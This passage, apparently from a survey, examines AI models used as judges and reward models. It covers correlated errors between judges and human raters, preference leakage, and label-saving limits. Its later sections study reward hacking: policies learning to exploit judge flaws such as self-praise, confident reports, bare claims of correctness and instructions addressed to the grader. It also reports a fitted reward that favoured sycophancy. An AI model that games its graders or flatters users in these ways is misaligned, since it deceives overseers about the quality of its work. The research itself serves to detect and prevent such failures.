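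In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a much longer statement of intent, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, and revised the list over several rounds. Each criterion describes a single behaviour, and a higher score always means more of that behaviour. For example, excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate criteria, because on a single scale from soft to harsh the best value would be somewhere in the middle.

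The reward is a weighted sum of the scores on 89 of the criteria. The constitution contains no numerical weights, so Gaebler and colleagues had each model they were training rank sample responses under the constitution. They then fitted the weights that best reproduced that model's rankings. The same model also scored the responses on each criterion.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three models, Google's Gemma 3, so the reward encouraged sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for another model and negative for the third. Gemma 3 had used the constitution as a guide for its rankings, and the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a clear statement of intent does not guarantee that a judge will follow it.

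Sycophancy is hard to detect in a single response because agreement with the user may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the judge compare each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. When they increased the penalty for sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. This also held for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

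They also adjusted the weight on helpfulness, using requests where the more helpful answer tends to be less safe. Raising the weight made responses more helpful but also more harmful. Under the constitution, responses should be both helpful and safe, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The weight lets the designer make that choice openly instead of leaving it to the judge, though the judge still rates how strongly a response shows each behaviour.

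For each prompt, the experiments used the reward to select the best response from a fixed set, then trained the model to imitate that response instead of using reinforcement learning. The policy therefore had little chance to find responses that exploit scoring errors, a known weakness of rubric judges.

### Judges for robots and computer screens

The record of a robot's behaviour is usually a video, so the judge must be a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text. *Intent‑Based Reward Inference for Value‑Aligned Reinforcement Learning* describes a system in which such a model compares an agent's behaviour with a goal stated in words. On standard simulated tasks, agents trained with this system did nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in rewards. Those tasks have clear measures of success, which makes the comparison possible, but they may be easier to judge than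 tasks in a cluttered living room.

Behaviour is harder to judge on real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) built a test from large collections of real robot recordings and found that no vision-language model, open or proprietary, did well across all the tasks. They then trained their own judges on this kind of data. In reinforcement learning on a real robot, rewards from their 8-billion-parameter judge led to better policies than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Rewards from people still worked better than either.

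When a language model judges a robot's behaviour from images, the person who writes the instruction states the intent, and the model decides whether the robot has carried it out. An instruction like "put the cup on the shelf" doesn't specify whether the cup may lie on its side or whether a scratch on the shelf matters. The model can settle such questions using its general knowledge of what people want, but only if the images show the cup and the scratch.

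Agents that operate computers through the screen are easier to judge, because software can often check the outcome directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. After 50 to 200 steps, the agent typically gets a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 otherwise. Web addresses, form contents and database entries give objective evidence of success for some tasks, but other tasks have goals too ambiguous for a fixed rule. Hu and colleagues report that designers increasingly combine rules, model judges and learned reward models, because the most reliable rewards are hard to extend to new tasks.

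A combined reward also limits how much the judge has to decide. If a user asks an agent to book a table and send the restaurant a polite note, a rule can confirm the date and the number of guests, so the judge only has to assess the note. For the floor-clearing robot, code could count the items it clears, and a model judge could look for broken pieces in the camera images.

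## In what senses a model's verdict is independent of human feedback

Human raters and a model judge might both pass one of the floor-clearing robot's attempts as clean. The model's verdict gives the designer more evidence only if the model might have rejected the attempt had the raters been wrong to pass it. People who call a model judge independent of human feedback can mean three different things.

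*Independence of origin* means that nobody trained the judge on human ratings. Wen and colleagues' labels from base models had this independence, but their labels from GPT-4o, a chat model, did not. It concerns only ratings, since a base model has still learned from a great deal of human writing. *Independence of error* means that, given the true answer, the judge is no more likely to be wrong where the raters are wrong than where they are right. *Independence from optimisation* means that nobody trained the policy to obtain the judge's approval.

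Each can hold without the other two.

| Judge | Origin | Error | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model that reads the robot's written reports and supplies its reward | Yes | No | No |
| A chat model that listens to a sound recording and supplies the reward | No | Yes | No |
| A reward model fitted to the raters' labels and used only for a final test | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, the raters and the base model both read the robot's reports, and the raters tend to believe long, confident ones. The base model's training data contained no ratings, but it included text by people with the same weakness, so the model is misled by the same reports. In the second row, human ratings of conversations shaped the chat model. The raters watch a video and miss objects that break outside the camera's view, while the chat model misses objects that break quietly. Their mistakes are unrelated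 if objects out of view break no more quietly than the rest. In the last row, the reward model copies the raters' mistakes, but the robot has never been trained on its scores.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether independence is desirable depends on what the verdict is used for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human raters can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The roles are easiest to tell apart when a rater and a designer disagree, for example about whether a response is harmful.

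On the *extension* model, the rater stands in for a designer who lacks the time to judge every case. The designer can overrule the rater, because the aim is to reproduce the designer's judgement. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the language model to their own preferences. They also screened out many applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

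On the *evidence* model, the rater's verdict is a reason for the designer to change her mind. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the *authority* model, the verdict is a reason to act even if the designer is still convinced it is mistaken, just as a losing candidate has a reason to accept an election result.

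Independent errors are valuable on the evidence model. On the extension model they are close to a defect, because a judge with its own views is a poor copy of the designer. Authority requires a different kind of independence, which is independence from the designer's control. Coyne calls combining authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because designers who select raters for agreement remove the independence that would give those raters authority.

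A model judge can play more than one role at once. In Coyne's reading of Constitutional AI, the designers extend their own judgement when they choose the principles. When the model applies a principle to a response, it supplies evidence from its pretraining text about what the words mean and how people use them. Coyne leaves open whether applying a principle might sometimes count as an exercise of authority, depending on what the model draws on.

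The case for authority looks weak, because evidence and authority have different requirements. A verdict is evidence if it varies with the truth. A thermometer reading meets that requirement but has no authority over anyone. Likewise, a lone rater has no authority just from being a rater. Coyne suggests that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent, at least implicitly, to being bound by them.

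A company could agree to be bound by a model's verdicts, as governments do when they set up agencies they can't overrule. But that would meet only one of the conditions. The people whose writing ends up in a training set are not a representative sample, and nobody asked them to decide anything. Even a model that perfectly predicted how a representative panel would vote would be more like an exit poll than an election. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. Any authority comes from that group, and the model extends the group's judgement to new cases.

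Coyne recommends different roles for different questions, and the same division helps with model judges.

| Question | Role Coyne recommends for raters | What a model's verdict can add |
|---|---|---|
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | More evidence, if its mistakes differ from the raters' |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's standards | A prediction of what the community thinks |
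| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with some evidence | The designers' taste, applied to new cases |
| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | A prediction of what a representative group would decide |

In the case of the floor-clearing robot, a judge may well be right about whether the vase is broken when the owner is wrong, because that is a question of fact. The owner decides whether breakage is acceptable. If she says she doesn't mind and the judge labels breakage as unwanted, the designer might ask her whether she has thought about the vase, but her answer settles the matter.

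Coyne also warns of something like "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits its raters with independent judgement while it keeps control of the outcome. Model judges make this easy. Bai and colleagues were open about rewording their principles, and such rewording is reasonable if the judge is an extension of its designers. But a company that reworded its judge's principles and then told the public that an independent AI had approved its product would misdescribe the judge's role.

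### When a rater and a judge make the same mistakes

A verdict's value as evidence depends on how the judge's errors relate to the raters'. Suppose a rater and a judge each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether anything broke, and each is wrong 20% of the time whatever the true answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of cases and both are right in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$. So they agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong $4/68 \approx 6\%$ of the time.

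Now let their errors have correlation $\rho$. If both have the error rate $e$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

At $\rho = 0.6$, the chance that both are wrong is $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 13.6\%$. The chance that both are right also rises by 9.6 points, to 73.6%, so when the two agree, they are wrong $13.6/87.2 \approx 16\%$ of the time.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They agree | An agreed verdict is wrong |
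|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 78% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 87% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

A rater's verdict alone is wrong 20% of the time. When the judge agrees with the rater, the chance of error falls by only about four percentage points at a correlation of 0.6, and not at all at a correlation of 1.

The agreement column is misleading in practice because designers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with raters, and in this table the judge that agrees most adds the least. High agreement can also mean that both sources are accurate. Two sources with independent errors, each wrong only 7% of the time, would also agree on 87% of cases. The designer can't distinguish these situations using the verdicts alone, and needs some cases with known answers.

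Adding more judges doesn't help much if they share their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a jury in which each question has its own chance $q$ that a judge gets it right:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here $p$ is a single judge's overall accuracy. When $\rho$ is high, most questions have a $q$ near 0 or 1, so the judges tend to be right or wrong together. With three judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time if their errors are independent and 19% of the time if the correlation is 0.6. Even with an unlimited number of judges, a majority vote at that correlation would be wrong about 18% of the time.

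In the paper's experiment, juries of one, three and five votes from a small model scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% on LLMBar, a benchmark for models used as judges. These results fit the theory, although a model that is wrong more than half the time is poorly suited to majority voting.

Some evidence suggests that judges and raters err in the same direction. Judges, like human raters, can favour longer answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested whether judges favour answers padded with harmless filler, and its measure of this bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and roughly 0.13 for the strongest ones. Williams's raters and Gemma 3 also both favoured flattery. These parallels come from separate studies, so they don't show whether a judge and a rater err on the same cases, which is what $\rho$ measures.

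### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model trained on people's choices belongs only partly to the human side of this comparison, because it usually starts out as a language model and the labels only adjust it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the rest on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary as an answer to value-laden questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

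In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists sort into *agency* (individual goals, as in "success" or "skills") and *communion* (relationships, as in "friends" or "love"). Across 27 questions about the best things, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed across 27 questions about the worst things. The effects were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

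The difference was already there in the language models. Christian and colleagues measured it with a score like the one in direct preference optimisation, but between two unrelated models. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma assigns to a word and $q$ the probability that Llama assigns to it, the word's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

The factor in front removes words that neither model would ever produce. In a comparison of a small Llama chat model with a small Gemma one, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol, at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models. The pretrained versions of the two small models showed the same split between agency and communion, so later training by the developers can't fully explain it.

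Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with the same data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed early and stopped changing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and that term may also preserve the base model's values.

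These results show that human labels don't fully determine a reward model's scores. Where labels are missing or sparse, the scores depend more on the base model. A designer who checks a human-trained reward model against an AI judge built on the same base model may therefore find agreement that comes from the base model and not from the human labels. We can infer little about errors from these results, though, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer and one-word answers are a narrow test.

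### Mistakes that models share

Using a judge from a different company might solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using data on more than 350 models. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
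|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even when they had different developers and designs. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

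The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. But test writers try to include at least one that looks right, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to choose it. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case good models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Some of the overlap among accurate models could therefore come from the test itself, though it's hard to see how that would explain a figure like 99.9%.

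In a third dataset, which is closer to the work of a judge, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own labels for 450 pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the shared error, because any quirk in a human rating makes all the models deviate from it in the same direction.

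Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models related to them. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

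Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. To measure resemblance, they compared how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

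For the rater and judge who agreed in 87.2% of cases when 68% was expected, this gives $0.192/0.32 = 0.6$, the same as their error correlation. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

Thirty-nine models answered over 8,700 difficult questions in two forms, multiple-choice and free-text. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely it resembled each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

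Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This is to be expected, since accurate models resemble a good judge partly because both are often right. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They also found, in a set of 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

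Differences between models can also be useful in training. In another experiment, small models labelled data, and larger models then trained on it. The larger model gained more when its mistakes differed from the small model's, since the labels could then provide information it lacked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are correlations, because no one has a way to make a model less like another without also making it less capable.

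Both studies compare models with other models, so they support scepticism about using one model to check another, but they are only indirect evidence about how a model judge compares with human raters. The most direct comparison with people that Goel and colleagues cite concerns image classifiers, where models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Neither study measured $\rho$ for a language model judge and a group of human raters, and it very likely varies with the task.

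### Judges and the models trained on their data

A policy can come to suit a judge even if it never trains on the judge's verdicts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, examined what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote the policy's training examples. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller pretrained models on each set of answers, giving each large model two "students". Finally, the large models judged contests between the students.

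Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of contests, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average for GPT-4o's student is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure of 60% is 20% higher than that average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%. The *preference leakage score* is the average of the two results, which here is 20%.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
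|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score only measures how much two judges differ, so a low score, like the one in the last row, could mean that both judges are fair or that they share a bias. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favour the same style, each will rate the other's student as highly as its own, and the bias will cancel out of the score. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels on pairs where one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's data. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, which is better evidence of an actual error.

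Leakage was weaker when the judge and teacher were less closely related. For Mistral students, it fell from 23.6% when the teacher was also the judge to 8.9% when the judge was a closely related model, and to 2.8% when the judge was an older model from the same family. Leakage also depended on the training method. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from these choices by direct preference optimisation. On this evidence, AI feedback passes on less of a judge's preferences than imitation does, though these students trained on a fixed set of comparisons and did not produce new responses for the judge to score.

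Style seems to account for much of the effect. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to do so was right 82% of the time. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher for subjective ones, where designers most need a judge.

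A held-out judge can therefore be independent of optimisation and still not be neutral. Wen and colleagues' judge was related to both of their assistants, but the assistants shared a base model, so a bias toward related models should have helped both about equally. That bias is therefore less likely to distort the comparison between them than a comparison with another company's assistant.

### How many human labels a judge can save

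A designer can correct a judge's mistakes by collecting some human labels as well. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can contribute when the aim is to measure how good a model is. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is truly right and 0 if not, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on it. True scores are expensive, so the designer has only $n$ of them, along with the judge's verdicts on a much larger number $N$ of other answers. A natural estimate of the model's accuracy is

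$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

The first term is the share of answers that the judge passes. The second uses the labelled answers to measure how far the judge's pass rate is too high or too low. If the judge passes 93% of answers, and its pass rate on the labelled ones is 3 percentage points too high, the estimate is 90%. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but the correction is uncertain because it uses only $n$ labels.

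The benefit depends on the correlation $r$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. (This is a different quantity from $\rho$, which relates two sets of errors.) Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of the two sources, the $n$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels without a judge. No other estimate that is right on average can do better, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample and the judge's verdicts are simply pass or fail.

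Their main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades answers correctly, then $r^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$. The judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge that passed every answer would be right 90% of the time but useless, because it would catch none of the wrong answers. The theorem covers judges that are no more accurate than this one, so they make at least 100 mistakes while looking for 100 wrong answers.

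| What the judge does, at 90% accuracy | $r^2$ | Labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones | 0.44 | 556 |
| Rejects 50 of the wrong answers and 50 right ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges agree with the truth equally often, but they save very different numbers of labels. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge could have that rate and save no labels.

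Skipping the human labels altogether is even riskier. A judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, so in the worst case it can't reliably rank two models less than 20 points apart. It can even reverse a ranking. If several models are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it is wrong, then on yes-or-no questions the judge marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, and the best model gets the lowest score.

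On real benchmarks, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass or fail increased the savings somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

The theorem is about measuring a model. It doesn't limit what a policy can learn from a judge, so it is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels can train a policy about as well as human labels can. But they needed people to compare the finished policies to establish this.

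The limit is also looser when judging is easier than doing the task. For the estimate given here, if the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can count for up to $2/\epsilon$ times their number, or up to 20 times if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes. Checking a floor for broken pieces may well be that much easier than clearing it without breaking anything, at least while the robot leaves the pieces where the judge can see them.

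## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

Designers usually choose a judge by testing candidates on a fixed set of answers and picking the most accurate. During training, however, the policy writes the answers, and they change with each update. A judge can stay accurate on the fixed set while its accuracy on the policy's answers collapses.

### Why test accuracy doesn't carry over

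Suppose 999 in every 1,000 wrong answers in a test set are ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 2% of them. The remaining one has an unusual feature, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers with that feature. The judge's *false-positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts, is

$$0.999 \times 0.02 + 0.001 \times 0.90 \approx 2.1\%.$$

During training, wrong answers with the feature earn a reward 45 times as often as those without it, so they become more common. Once half of the policy's wrong answers have the feature, the judge's false-positive rate is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 46\%$. The judge hasn't changed, and repeating the original test would still give 2.1%.

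*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program or a model checks each response, usually against a known answer. Almost all the error rates it collects come from fixed sets of outputs. In one exception, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. That study didn't train a policy against the judge, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

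A judge's test accuracy is still a rough guide to whether training against it will help. In another study, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But accuracy is a poor guide to finer choices between judges. One checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, yet using it as the reward improved the policy's results by only 0.8 points.

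The kind of error matters more than the rate. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, and does both at random, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

If a judge rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is smaller than with a perfect judge, which slows training, but it still favours right answers, so training isn't misdirected. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Models vary in how much error they tolerate, and another collapsed when 30% of the rewards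 were reversed.

An error that depends on a feature of the response can do far more damage than a random error, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing a certain word. Final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw produced a reward only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit it.

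The survey by Wang and colleagues offers a general reason for such failures. A single score gives the same number to many different behaviours, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn equal reward, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### True reward, bias and noise

A different team, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three parts:

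$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

The first part is the true reward. The bias $B(y)$ covers everything the judge consistently rewards or punishes apart from quality, such as length or flattery. The noise $\epsilon$ varies at random between judgements.

The bias is a fixed function of the response. A judge that gives an extra point for flattery gives the same point at the start and end of training. What can grow is the average of $B$ over the responses the policy writes, as more of them come to contain flattery. Reward hacking, on this account, means that the average bias rises over training time $t$ while the average true reward stalls or falls:

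$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0.$$

Noise cannot grow in this way, because no feature of a response predicts it.

Suppose the floor-clearing robot writes a report on each attempt, a judge scores the report, and a confident tone adds 3 points. Before training, 10% of reports are confident and the true reward averages 5, so the average score is $5 + 0.3 = 5.3$. After training, 90% are confident and the true reward averages 4.8, so the average score is $4.8 + 2.7 = 7.5$. A designer who sees only the scores will conclude that the robot has improved by 2.2 points, although its average true reward has fallen by 0.2.

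Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already found this pattern in learned reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As they optimised a policy against a reward model, the policy's score from that model kept rising, while its score from a stronger "gold" model rose at first and then fell.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

With a real judge, nobody can observe the three parts separately. CHERRL, a test environment built by Wang and colleagues, makes this possible by adding a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge checks each response for one feature, and the policy's reward is the ordinary score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The ordinary score stands in for the true reward.

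The experiments covered four biases: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a set layout. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained twice with each bias, once on following instructions and once on answering health questions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking.

| Injected bias | Task | Odds ratio | Training step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
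| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Set layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessings | Instructions | – | Never |
| Set layout | Health | – | Never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. At 0.53, if 20% of unsuccessful responses praised themselves, only about 12% of successful ones did. Hacking tended to begin sooner when the feature was more common in successful responses, probably because training on those responses also made the feature more common. This is only a correlation, and it comes from just six runs.

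Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The layout was the exception. The model produced it in only 66% of attempts even when explicitly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't make the layout spread faster.

The damage to the policy varied. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, and training with the ordinary judge raised this to 47.4. Training with a judge biased towards self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training with a judge biased towards certain words raised it only to 44.4. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a language model, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after training without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to some of the hacked behaviour. Their own stand-in for the true reward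 is also a language model's score, so it may have similar weaknesses.

### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Real judges have many flaws. Some accept a single punctuation mark as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, even when they have the reference answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) set out to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first.

A flaw can spread only if the policy sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the flaw's *exposure*. If $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the flaw, and $\text{FPR}$ is the judge's false-positive rate on such responses, then a training step with 256 responses yields on average

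$$256 \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

rewards for the flaw. One that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$ rewards a step. Another that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2.

If a flaw needs about 400 rewards to take hold, the first flaw would reach that number in 128 steps at a constant rate and the second in 347, even though someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second. In practice the rate rises as a flaw spreads, and the flaws that took hold in the experiments had received between 234 and 804 rewards.

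Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of flawed answer, including random characters, instructions addressed to the grader, bare claims to be correct, and openings that promise reasoning and then stop. To measure false-positive rates, they gave each judge one typical example of each kind on 471 problems. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses on its own. So before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on examples of which about a quarter were flawed and the rest correct. They made three versions of the policy, and each kind of flaw appeared at 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third, so its frequency was unrelated to how readily the judges accepted it.

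The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four of them covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine used three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls with no flaws added. A run counted as exploitation when the share of answers that were wrong in one particular way but accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check. This happened in 12 runs.

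| Predictor | First exploited flaw had the highest value (of 12 runs) | Chance of ranking an exploited flaw above an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 97% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 | 94% |
| How often the policy produces the flaw | 2 | 85% |
| Judge's test accuracy | – | 38% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, and guessing would score 50%. Test accuracy did worse than guessing, although with four judges this may be chance. One judge was a verifier fine-tuned from another, and its test accuracy was higher (97.9% compared with 93.3%). But it accepted two of the flaws on more than 60% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one run for the less accurate judge.

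The difference in exposure can be seen only when the two rates favor different flaws, so Lyu and colleagues ran six more experiments with two flaws each, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Flawed examples made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and those based on exposure correctly identified which flaw would take hold, and in which period, in all six experiments.

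In four other runs, they made the judge reject one flaw by rule. Exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in three of them. When they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited in the original run, the policy exploited another instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Fixing flaws one at a time may therefore help a designer very little.

### Why exploitation happened only on hard problems

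All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The judges accepted flawed answers as often on easy problems as on hard ones, so their error rate can't explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which most studies in this area use.

In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With eight responses and rewards of 1 or 0, an accepted response has an advantage of

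$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If only one of the eight is accepted, its advantage is about 2.5. If six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a flawed answer may be the only one in its group to earn anything, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, it competes with correct answers.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The formula also explains why one flaw sometimes replaces another. Once most of a group has the first flaw, the average is close to that flaw's acceptance rate, and only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can become more common. Exposure before training doesn't predict these later changes.

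### The judge that no policy exploited

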